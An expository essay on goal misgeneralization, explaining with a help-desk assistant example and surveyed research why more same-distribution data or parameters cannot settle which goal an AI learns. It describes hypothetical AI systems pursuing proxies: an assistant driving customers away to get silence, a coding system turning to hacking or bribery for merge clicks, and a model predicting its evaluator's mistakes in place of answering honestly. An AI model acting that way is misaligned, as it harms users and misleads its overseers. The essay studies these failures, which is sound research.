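# Why more data and larger models need not settle which goal an AI system learns

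## The argument: better fit does not choose between goals that fit equally well

In goal misgeneralization, a machine learning system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen because engineers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system by hand. They choose a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure that changes those numbers until the network's outputs score well on a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that depends on what the system's actions bring about. Because the training procedure responds only to the score, it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation. The score therefore cannot determine which of them the finished system will pursue elsewhere.

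Larger networks and larger datasets have improved AI systems at almost everything else, but they need not prevent goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes the problem to "training on a limited amount of data". This is correct if "limited" refers to the kinds of examples in the dataset, but misleading if it refers only to their number.

### A help-desk assistant

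Suppose a software company trains an assistant to handle customers' problems by chat. After each conversation, an engineer inspects the customer's account, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 if it has fixed the problem and 0 if it has not. The reward is always accurate. In training, every customer keeps writing until the problem is fixed and then stops. An assistant whose goal is to fix problems therefore does the same things, and earns the same reward, as one whose goal is to get customers to stop writing.

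After release, the customers are less patient. Some give up when the assistant asks them for the third time to restart the computer. An assistant that pursues silence can now get it faster by repeating that request than by fixing the problem.

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue in training and afterwards, which here is fixing the problem. A *proxy goal*, here silence, calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most or all training situations. A *distinguishing example* is a situation in which the two goals call for different behaviour, such as a conversation with a customer who would give up. The *distinguishing share*, α, is the fraction of training examples that are distinguishing. The proxy is *perfectly correlated* with the intended goal when α is zero and imperfectly correlated when α is greater than zero.

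This vocabulary follows *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), where the exact definition is deliberately asymmetric. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training in it gives no signal against the proxy. A situation is possibly distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the intended goal. The word "possibly" matters for the help desk because even an impatient customer falls silent after a real fix. An assistant that pursues silence might therefore fix the problem anyway, and then the reward has nothing to correct.

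### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, a video-game agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, which was always at the end during training. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They call the reward used in training the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioural objective. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's recorded behaviour: that it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, or from an arbitrary fixed policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralization requires that the agent earn low reward in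 the new environment and that its behaviour be more probable, on average, under the goal-directed explanation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a definition meant to cover any learning system, with or without rewards. Behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if an observer can view it as performing that task well, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. A system misgeneralizes if it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour in a new setting is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Provisionally, they count a system as capable of a task if a small amount of further tuning would make it do the task. For example, a help-desk assistant has misgeneralized its goal if it brushes off customers whose problems it could solve. If it struggles because the company has launched an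 unfamiliar product, it has only failed in capability. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal explicitly, let alone to have desires.

The failure also differs from *specification gaming*, in which the reward is wrong. If the company had rewarded silence, an assistant that pursued silence would be doing what it was rewarded for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction. It attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to one that is consistent with several goals.

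### Three things that "scaling" can mean

The company could collect another million chats with the same sort of customer, in the same proportions. This would be *same-distribution data*, meaning more examples from the same source as the first ones, called the *training distribution*. The company could instead train a network with more parameters on the data it already has. Or it could deliberately raise α by collecting new kinds of examples, such as chats with impatient customers.

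Large training runs usually change all of these together, because a bigger model is trained on more text and the additional text comes from more places. The literature often groups them too. Shah and colleagues, for example, recommend more diverse training data as a remedy and add that increasing the scale of the model, dataset or computation can often improve robustness. They leave open how goal misgeneralization changes with scale.

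Shah and colleagues trained agents in a simple grid world, rewarding them for collecting apples and penalizing them for colliding with monsters. The agents could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all dead before the end, but these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. The longer training episodes provided more experience, but they also included situations without monsters, which would have been rare even in thousands of additional short episodes.

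Even the effect of parameter count alone is hard to determine from released models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small language models repeat a tool call that has just failed, found that the problem was milder in the larger model within each family, where the training data were roughly the same. Across families, larger models did not consistently do better, and two models of similar size could differ widely. The study therefore bases its conclusion about scale on the comparisons within families.

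### The argument in steps

1. On the training distribution, the intended goal and the proxy call for the same behaviour and so earn the same reward.
2. More examples from that distribution preserve the tie, since each new example rewards both goals alike.
3. More parameters do not remove the tie, since the reward depends on behaviour and not on the size of the network that produces it.
4. So the learner's *inductive bias*, its preference among rules that fit the training data equally well, decides which goal it learns.

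Step 1 is exactly true only when α is zero. Suppose one training customer in a thousand gives up easily, and the silence-seeking assistant fails all of these customers but serves the rest perfectly. Its average reward per conversation is 0.999, while an assistant with the intended goal earns 1. In general, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a proxy that is optimal except in a fraction α of conversations falls behind by at most α on average, and a training procedure that stops slightly short of the optimum may never close so small a gap. Reinforcement learning experiments that vary α test how far the argument still holds when the goals fit only approximately equally well. Studies of language models also bear on step 1, because text from the whole internet may already contain the examples that separate a goal from its proxies.

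An imperfect correlation also weakens step 2. With ten times as many conversations, the average gap stays at 0.001, but there are ten times as many impatient customers. If one customer in a thousand is impatient, a sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them, and a sample of 10,000 has a chance below one in 20,000. If α is zero, even the largest sample includes none. Formal results on unlimited data, and classifier experiments that add only more data of the same kind, test step 2.

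A flawed reward can also break the tie in step 1 in favour of the wrong goal. If the engineer who inspects the accounts sometimes takes silence as proof of a fix, silence earns more reward than fixing does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that, under a flawed reward, the motives training favours most are usually not the ones the developer intended. More data with the same flaw would then strengthen the proxy. The argument sets this case aside by assuming a correct reward, so it concerns the problem that remains even when the designers have specified everything properly.

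Step 3 claims only that adding parameters cannot make the reward higher for one of two goals that produce identical behaviour. Adding parameters can still affect which goal a network learns. A small network might be able to detect whether a customer is still writing but not whether the software runs again. A larger one could do both, so adding parameters can make it possible to learn the intended goal. It can also change the inductive bias. Classifier experiments that vary only the size of the network test what happens in practice, as do surveys of released image-text models, though less cleanly.

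The remaining step is step 4, on which the practical conclusion depends. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization: training diverse enough to produce robust capabilities, and a proxy that later diverges from the goal. They consider both so common that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, and they expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the goal, either because they use simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback. Silence fits this description because the assistant can detect it from the elapsed time in every chat, while a fix depends on the inner workings of the product. A general preference for simple rules, known as simplicity bias, would also favor silence.

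When several goals fit the data equally well, a system may still learn the intended one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists simplicity among several influences on which motive a system learns. It adds that intended motives may start with an advantage, because developers describe them to the model and because the model has learned from human writing. Experiments that vary pretraining (broad training on general data) before an ambiguous fine-tuning task (narrower training for a purpose) test this possibility directly, and studies of which goals larger networks tend to learn test whether size helps. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this account omits reflection. A system that deliberates about its own motives might change them, and the essay says this could turn out to be the dominant cause.

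Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial parameters and the particular mazes they encountered. Many went to the line and others to the gem, and most could still navigate the maze. The likely cause is that screens make yellow from red and green light, so an agent could learn to find the line through either colour channel. Inductive bias therefore sets the odds of learning each goal, and sometimes those odds are close to even.

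### Why much of the evidence comes from classifiers

Many of the experiments that isolate one ingredient of scale use classifiers, which assign a label to an input such as a photograph, rather than agents. The classifier's counterpart of a proxy goal is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in training but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy case in which a network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, the object's shape, its location and the number of white pixels each identify it. Test images from the same source cannot show which rule a network has learned, but images that varied the size or position of the objects showed that a standard network had learned location.

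Classifiers are popular partly because they take little computing time to train. An experimenter can set how often the spurious feature agrees with the label, keep everything else fixed and retrain many times. Agents take longer. A single training run in the original maze took Ramanauskas and Şimşek about 40 hours on a graphics processor, and they reached more than 1,000 agents only after simplifying the maze until a run took 40 minutes. There is also a principled reason to study classifiers in place of agents. Shah and colleagues count an image classifier's reliance on spurious features as goal misgeneralization, for example when a system meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays detects which hospital took them.

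A classifier is an imperfect stand-in for an agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that capability and goal are hard to separate in a classifier. If the X-ray system fails at a new hospital, it may be unable to recognize pneumonia, or it may have that ability and not use it. In reinforcement learning, capability and goal correspond roughly to knowing how the environment works and knowing what earns reward. An agent can also act to bring about its proxy. A classifier that relies on the hospital cannot move the patient, but a help-desk assistant can cause silence, including in ways that no training conversation contained.

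The argument applies only to goals that fit equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a model that does well on its training source fails in use. In underspecified cases, many models fit equally well, and something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which one training produces. In structural cases, the spurious feature improves the fit. For instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged suspicious, and those judgments could rely on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate classifier for that source would use the ink. Better fit then favors the wrong rule. This can't happen at the help desk as long as the reward is correct, because no other goal can earn more than fixing the problem. So when a classifier relies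 more on a spurious feature as it grows, the reason may be that the feature improves its fit, which would be little evidence about tied goals.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Chunky Post-Training* that work on classifiers usually starts from a well-defined correct feature. By contrast, the data that teach a language model to refuse, sympathize or write code seldom specify when it should do so. In borderline cases, there may be no settled fact about what the intended rule requires, and so no correct label to score the model against.

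Evidence from agents is also limited. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found that the examples then available showed goal misgeneralization only in behaviour, and that it was often hard to distinguish from a failure of capability. Classifier results are best taken as evidence about how learners choose between rules that fit the data equally well, and as weaker evidence about what an agent would do with the goal it learned.

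### Greater capability in the service of the wrong goal

If scale improved everything except the choice of goal, the result could be worse than no improvement. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain this with a system that has two learned parts, one that predicts the consequences of actions and one that scores them. Better predictions make the system less likely to blunder in a new situation, but if the scoring part is biased, they also make it better at reaching the wrong outcome. A help-desk assistant with a better model of people would identify sooner which customers will give up and what to write to them.

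Shah and colleagues observed this in a small experiment. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a partner that knew the order, then replaced the partner with one that visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and collected large penalties, while random movement would usually have earned about zero. They also imagine a much more capable programming system that aims to get humans to click the "merge" button, which accepts a proposed change to the code, rather than to make useful changes. Writing useful code is the best way to get clicks until the system is capable enough for hacking and bribery to work better.

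Ngo and colleagues argue that a system capable enough to understand exactly what its developers wanted may still not have that goal. Their reason is that training selects goals for low error and according to inductive bias, and knowing what the developers wanted does not by itself give the system a reason to adopt it. The argument is sound, but it leaves open whether such knowledge shifts the inductive bias.

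*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* observes that companies are unlikely to deploy systems with badly misdirected goals if such goals tend to come with failing capabilities, which would limit the danger in practice. It is also uncertain whether a system that learns a wrong goal would pursue it over long periods. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rated this possibility anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on inductive biases and the setting of use, and reported that no one had yet observed it.

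## Formal results: what unlimited data from one source leaves undetermined

Neither more data from the same source nor more parameters will break a tie between two goals. These two steps of the argument follow from the definitions in a few lines and need no experiment.

### The proof for a perfectly correlated proxy

Let P be the training distribution, and let f and g be two rules that assign an action to each situation. A loss function measures how badly an action scores in a situation, and a rule's expected loss is its average loss over P. If f and g assign the same action to every situation that can occur under P, they have the same loss in each of those situations. They therefore have the same expected loss, and the same total loss on any sample from P, however large. When training responds only to these losses, the data provide no evidence for choosing f over g.

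An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so the proof for agents needs one more step. Two agents that act alike in the first situation have the same chances of reaching each possible second situation. They act alike there too, and the same reasoning applies at each step until the episode ends. Each possible episode, along with its rewards, therefore has the same probability for both agents.

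Suppose a large network can represent every rule that a small one can, for instance because it is the small network with extra units whose weights can be zero. Any rule that fits the data perfectly in the small network is then also available in the large one, so adding parameters may enlarge the set of perfectly fitting rules but cannot shrink it. Adding examples shrinks the set only if some example conflicts with a rule in it.

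*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. The objectives diverge substantially if, in some new situation, every policy that is best for the second does very badly on the first. The paper states formally that when both conditions hold, a training method that could output any agent that is optimal in training could output one that pursues the second objective in the new situation.

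The phrase "may output any" means the theorem assumes that the method's inductive bias does not exclude the bad agent. Under this assumption, good training scores cannot guarantee the intended goal, but the theorem does not give a probability of failure. It would not apply to a method that reliably selected the intended goal.

### Models that fit equally well

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification, in which many models fit the data equally well, with an epidemic forecast. The forecasting model's two unknowns are the rate β at which infected people transmit the disease and the average number of days D they remain infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts determine this difference but not β or D separately.

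For example, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. At the peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and about 5 per cent in the second. More precise counts from the early weeks would not help a forecaster choose between the two. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start. The equations were exactly right, so the only problem was missing information, which could come from counts later in the epidemic or from medical evidence about how long patients stay infectious.

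A similar problem arises with real genetic data. Some genetic variants almost always occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects a trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye, each using different variants from these clusters. The models were about equally accurate for the mostly British population they were trained on, but their accuracy varied much more for other people. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on British data would have done little to find one that worked well for other people.

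Underspecification can also come from having more parameters than examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with a random first layer, letting the numbers of examples, neurons and inputs grow in fixed proportion. Two such networks with different random first layers have the same error on the training source, but a small shift in the inputs, designed to harm one of them, can triple its error while hardly affecting the other. Unlike this kind of ambiguity, an exact tie between goals remains however far the examples outnumber the parameters.

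### How many examples rule out an imperfect proxy

If training situations are independent draws and a fraction α of them are distinguishing, the chance that n draws include none is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 draws, this is the earlier figure of 37 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of at least one distinguishing example requires roughly 3/α draws, which is 3,000 when α is one in a thousand and 3 million when it is one in a million. If α is zero, the data will not include a distinguishing example however many draws are made.

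The number of proxies to rule out matters much less than how rarely they fail. If k proxies each have a distinguishing share of at least α, the chance that any of them fits all n examples is at most k(1 − α)ⁿ. With a million proxies and α = 0.001, about 17,000 examples bring this chance down to 5 per cent, which is less than six times the number needed for a single proxy.

These figures are optimistic about training. They assume that a single failure eliminates a goal, but a goal may survive rare failures in real training. They also assume that an agent with the proxy goal acts wrongly in every distinguishing situation. If the help-desk assistant that pursues silence fixes the problem for half of the impatient customers, only the other half provide evidence against that goal, and the effective share is α/2.

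The draws may not be independent either. Suppose the software company serves many client firms. In one firm in a thousand, all the staff are impatient customers who give up easily, and in the other firms nobody is. If 10,000 training chats come from 100 firms, the chance that they include no impatient customer is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Adding chats from new firms would lower that chance, but adding another 10,000 from the same firms would not.

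### Distinguishing examples need a correct score

An example that distinguishes two goals helps only if its score reflects the intended one. Suppose the engineer stops inspecting accounts and gives a reward of 1 whenever the customer stops writing. If a problem has a fix, an assistant that pursues fixes and one that pursues silence can both get the reward. If it has none, the first assistant says so, the customer keeps writing, and the reward is 0, while the second wears the customer down and gets 1. If such cases make up a fraction ε of chats, the silence-seeking assistant's lead in total reward grows with the data, to about εn after n chats.

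Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training more on situations that distinguish between possible goals, but they assume the reward is reliable there. They acknowledge that it may be wrong in such corner cases. This is a serious limitation because designers are least likely to have checked the reward in situations they did not anticipate.

The original evaluator can never supply the right score for one important proxy, which is to predict what that evaluator will think. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that answers questions and earns a reward when an evaluator judges the answer correct. The intended goal is for the system to report what it believes. For example, a system might learn to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes during training and the system can learn the pattern in those mistakes, every agent that is optimal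 under all conditions predicts the engineer's verdict, including the mistakes.

The company could avoid this by training only on code that the engineer judges perfectly, but then honest answers would always match predictions of the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce a system with either goal, answering honestly or predicting the verdict. If the system knows the right answer, the two goals lead to different answers only where the engineer is wrong, so every example that could distinguish them has a wrong label. Distinguishing them requires a better evaluator, such as a test that runs the code, or evidence about what happens inside the network.

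### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Developers face the same ambiguity when they try to work out a trained agent's goal by watching it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer, from an agent's behaviour, the reward function it is maximizing. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized every reward function that fits a given policy. They assumed that the observer knows the environment and that the agent behaves optimally. In the simplest case, the observer also knows what the agent would do in each of a finite number of states.

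Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as follows. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, I is the identity matrix, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward expected from each state. The inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those reached by any other action. Many rewards usually satisfy it. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy is then optimal.

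Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what an agent should do. The ambiguity matters when two reward functions fit the same behaviour in one environment but make different behaviour optimal in another.

An agent that sometimes takes inferior actions reveals more about its reward, because the frequency of each action indicates how much worse it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what remains unknown even when the observer knows all the agent's action probabilities. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward. The observer can see that the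 agent favors an action but cannot tell whether it does so for the immediate reward or for the future the action leads to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no estimation method can distinguish two rewards that produce the same distribution of data, however rich the data are.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward can also take any value in situations that never occur under the observed policy. This is closer to the help-desk case, where, if no customer in training ever gives up, the observed behaviour is compatible with any reward for driving customers away.

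In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. They assume finite environments and data that follow the learner's model of how people choose. For most kinds of data, they found that the ambiguity is harmless if the agent is used in the environment the data came from, because all the remaining reward functions lead to acceptable policies there, but that it can become harmful if the environment changes.

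Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and its average reward is 0.5. The outcomes could be worth 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, or 100 and −99. Behaviour in this environment depends only on the average, so observing it cannot distinguish these possibilities. If the probability of A rises to 90 per cent, the average becomes 0.9, 0.1 or 80.1 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward compatible with the old data can have any average value. This result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the action.

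The kind of data can matter even within one environment. If people compare short fragments of behaviour, and their errors follow a particular formula in which mistakes are more common when the fragments are close in value, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. This result depends on the formula, which real human judgments are unlikely to follow exactly. Even if they did, the comparisons would give no information about the reward for steps that are impossible in training but become possible later.

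### How many environments are enough

Observing the same agent in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour in two environments determines its reward up to a constant if the effects of actions differ enough between them. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can learn all that behaviour can reveal from a small number of environments, which grows logarithmically.

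In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) specify what a new environment must add to narrow down the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from a goal and contact with lava. Feedback in an environment can show how much lava matters only if some available paths touch more of it than others. If a second environment allows a kind of contrast between paths that the first does not, some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first but conflicts with feedback from the second.

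They also tested a teaching algorithm that picks environments for the new contrasts they offer. In simple grid worlds, the resulting rewards led to almost optimal behaviour in layouts the learner had never seen. The same number of queries spread at random did worse, even though they covered slightly more environments.

For classifiers, the required number can be much larger than two. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) assume unlimited examples from each of E training environments. Every example has invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in all environments, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. The classifier receives a linear mixture of the two and is trained by invariant risk minimization, which searches for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment.

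They prove that, apart from special coincidences, this method discards the environmental features if the number of environments, E, is greater than the number of environmental features, d. If E is d or less, and no environment's average features are a linear combination of the others', the method's best solution uses environmental features. With 20 such features, the method needs at least 21 environments to discard them, even if each environment provides unlimited data. The method cannot rule out a combination of environmental features if the same classifier is optimal for it in every environment. Each environment imposes one equation on the combination's d weights, and some combination satisfies all the equations unless there are more equations than weights.

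This requirement looks far more demanding than Cao and colleagues' two environments because each environment supplies much more information in their setting. Their observer knows the probability of every action in every state, and each probability gives an equation. In both cases, the result depends on how many independent constraints the data provide.

The linear theorem has limited relevance to modern networks because it concerns a special training method and a case in which environmental features improve the fit, so a standard classifier would use them however many environments it saw. For non-linear classifiers, a large number of training environments is not enough by itself to prevent reliance on environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores these features on all but a tiny fraction of the training examples but relies on them for almost every example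 from a sufficiently different environment. They prove that such a classifier exists and scores almost perfectly, though not that training would find it. Ruling it out would require training environments that cover roughly the whole range of conditions in which the classifier will be used.

### New data that vary only some features

Suppose the software company does add impatient customers to its training data and scores those chats correctly, but all the new customers give up because the assistant asks them a third time to restart the computer. The assistant might learn not to ask a third time and still drive customers away with long questionnaires. The new data would have ruled out one version of the proxy but left others.

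*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyses a similar problem in classifiers. To create counterfactually augmented data, people make a small edit to an example so that its correct label changes. For instance, if a picture caption says that two children are eating pizza, the statement "the two children are eating" is true, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. A classifier trained on many such pairs should learn which words matter, but if the editors only change verbs, it may learn to ignore the number of children.

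Joshi and He analyze a linear model with unlimited data. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, some robust features that always predict it, and some spurious features that predict it only in training. A complete edit flips the label and moves all the robust features to values typical of the opposite label, while leaving the spurious features unchanged. In the combined original and edited data, each spurious feature occurs equally often with both labels, so it has no correlation with the label and the fitted model gives it a weight of zero, as intended.

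If an edit changes only some of the robust features, the others stay the same while the label flips, so the model gives them a weight of zero too. Let m be the edited features' share of the robust features' total squared strength, and suppose the robust and spurious features are equally strong, with the noise and total strength both set to 1. The model's error, measured as its average squared distance from the ideal robust model, is then 1/2 − m/(1 + m). Without any edited data, the error is 1/6. Complete edits (m = 1) reduce it to zero, but edits that cover only a quarter of the squared strength (m = 1/4) raise it to 0.3.

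These formulas imply that edited data do more harm than good when m is below 0.5. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.767, which does not follow from their stated assumptions. Under either threshold, adding correctly labelled data of a new kind can be worse than adding no data.

Their experiments with a pretrained language model are consistent with the analysis. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and every training set had 1,400 examples. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79 per cent on new edits of that type but 55 per cent on edits involving negation, where a model trained on ordinary examples scored 69 per cent. Accuracy on a different dataset rose when Joshi and He increased the variety of edits without adding examples.

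More edits of the kind people usually write did not have the same effect. On the different dataset, edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He suggest that ordinary data become more varied as the dataset grows, while editors keep using the same few patterns. In the elimination arithmetic, an ordinary dataset may have a small but positive distinguishing share for many proxies, whereas the edited one has a large share for only a few.

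The editors also often created a contradiction by inserting a word such as "not". This strengthened a spurious feature of the original data, in which negation already predicted contradiction. On test examples that contained negation but no contradiction, models trained on the edited data were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

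## Formal results: when more examples overcome a preference for the simpler rule

In the elimination arithmetic, we assumed that a single failure rules out a proxy. But a learner that prefers simple rules may keep a simple proxy despite many failures. To calculate how many, we need to measure the preference for simplicity and the evidence from failures in the same unit. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, lets us measure both in bits.

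### Two costs in bits

The principle treats learning as a form of compression. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a sequence of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print the sequence, so anyone who notices the pattern can transmit it in far fewer than 10,000 bits. A sequence of coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

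Suppose two people both have the records of N help-desk chats, but only one of them knows in which chats the assistant fixed the problem. She wants to send the other these yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible. She can first send a rule that predicts the label from the record, and then send whatever he needs to correct the rule's errors:

total cost = bits to state the rule + N × average bits per example to correct its errors.

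The number of bits needed to correct a rule's predictions depends on the probability the rule assigns to each true label. If that probability is p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to convey the label. Suppose the rule "the assistant has fixed the problem if the customer has stopped writing" is right in 99 per cent of chats and assigns each of its predictions a probability of 0.99. Conveying the true label then takes 0.0145 bits when the prediction is correct and 6.64 bits when it is wrong, for an average of about 0.081 bits per chat. A rule that always assigns the true label a probability of 1 needs no bits for corrections.

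Ordinary training explicitly reduces only the number of bits needed to correct the rule's predictions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number equals the cross-entropy loss, the usual score for training a classifier. The loss does not include the bits needed to state the rule, and standard penalties on a network's weights do not capture all the information the network contains. The formula can therefore predict what a network learns only if training has a built-in preference for rules that are short in some relevant sense.

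### The crossover point

Suppose the intended rule takes more bits to state than the proxy but fewer bits per example to correct. With few examples, the proxy has the lower total cost. The totals are equal at

N* = (extra bits to state the intended rule) ÷ (extra correction bits per example for the proxy),

and above N* the intended rule is cheaper.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the intended rule is always right but takes 500 bits more to state than the silence rule. If the silence rule is wrong in 1 per cent of chats, correcting it takes about 0.081 bits per chat, so N* is 500 ÷ 0.081, or about 6,200. If it is wrong in 0.1 per cent, correcting it takes only about 0.0114 bits per chat, and N* rises to about 43,800. If it is never wrong, there is no crossover, and the silence rule stays 500 bits shorter however many chats the company collects.

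At these crossover points, the silence rule has failed about 62 times in the 1 per cent case and 44 times in the 0.1 per cent case. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure requires only 300 and 3,000 chats respectively, so the preference for simplicity multiplies the data needed by about 20 in the first case and 15 in the second. Fewer failures are enough when they are rarer, because each unexpected label then takes more bits to encode.

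This preference is not a mistake. Grünwald defends it as a strategy for small samples, where a complicated rule is likely to fit chance patterns in the data, not as a belief that the world is simple. As the sample grows, a learner using this strategy selects more complicated rules.

### A test with coloured digits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks change rules at the dataset sizes this theory predicts. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The intended feature was the digit's shape, but its colour also carried information. The images came from two environments. In one, digits of 5 or more were red and smaller digits green, and in the other the colours were reversed.

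In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time, while shape always did. Colour is easy to learn, but correcting its errors takes about 0.81 bits per image, so the theory predicts that networks will use colour when trained on few images and shape when trained on many.

Testing this requires an estimate of how many bits each rule takes to state. No program can compute the shortest possible description of every rule, so Marty and colleagues used a method called prequential coding. They first made a dataset by shuffling all the features except one, such as shape, so that only that feature was informative. They trained a network on a few of these images and calculated how many bits it needed to encode the labels of the next batch. Then they trained a new network on all the images used so far, encoded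 the labels of a larger batch, and repeated the process. Early networks predict badly, so they need more bits than the final network would have needed for the same labels. The total of these extra bits is the estimated length of the rule. For example, if networks needed half a bit extra per label for the first 200 images and nothing extra after that, the estimated length would be 100 bits.

By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The calculation also included partly learned versions of each rule, such as one that recognizes only the rough outline of a digit. These versions are shorter to state but need more correction.

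Marty and colleagues then trained networks on the original images, using datasets of many sizes. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point, the dataset size at which shuffling shape began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling colour, closely matched the prediction. When they made colour less reliable, networks switched from colour to shape at smaller dataset sizes, also as predicted.

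Across all the variations tested, including those in the second scenario below, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation alone would not show, because correlation is unaffected by a constant error.

This is good evidence that the trade-off governs which feature these networks use, but weaker evidence that networks prefer rules that are short by some independent standard, because the complexity estimates came from training the same kind of network on the same kind of image. The experiment shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they will use when both are available. Designers can't make that prediction for a proxy they haven't thought of, because they wouldn't know what to shuffle.

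### When more of the same data favours the wrong rule

In the second scenario of Marty and colleagues, the intended rule was no longer the best predictor of the training labels. They flipped 15 per cent of the labels at random, so shape was right at most 85 per cent of the time. The colour of each digit depended on its label after the flipping. Half the images came from each environment, which made colour useless on its own, but a network that knew the environment could predict the label from the colour without error.

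A watermark in the last column of pixels revealed the environment. Each environment had its own set of 50 random patterns, so a network had to memorize 100 patterns to use this cue fully. A rule that uses the watermark therefore takes many bits to describe, but it saves about 0.61 bits per image compared with using shape.

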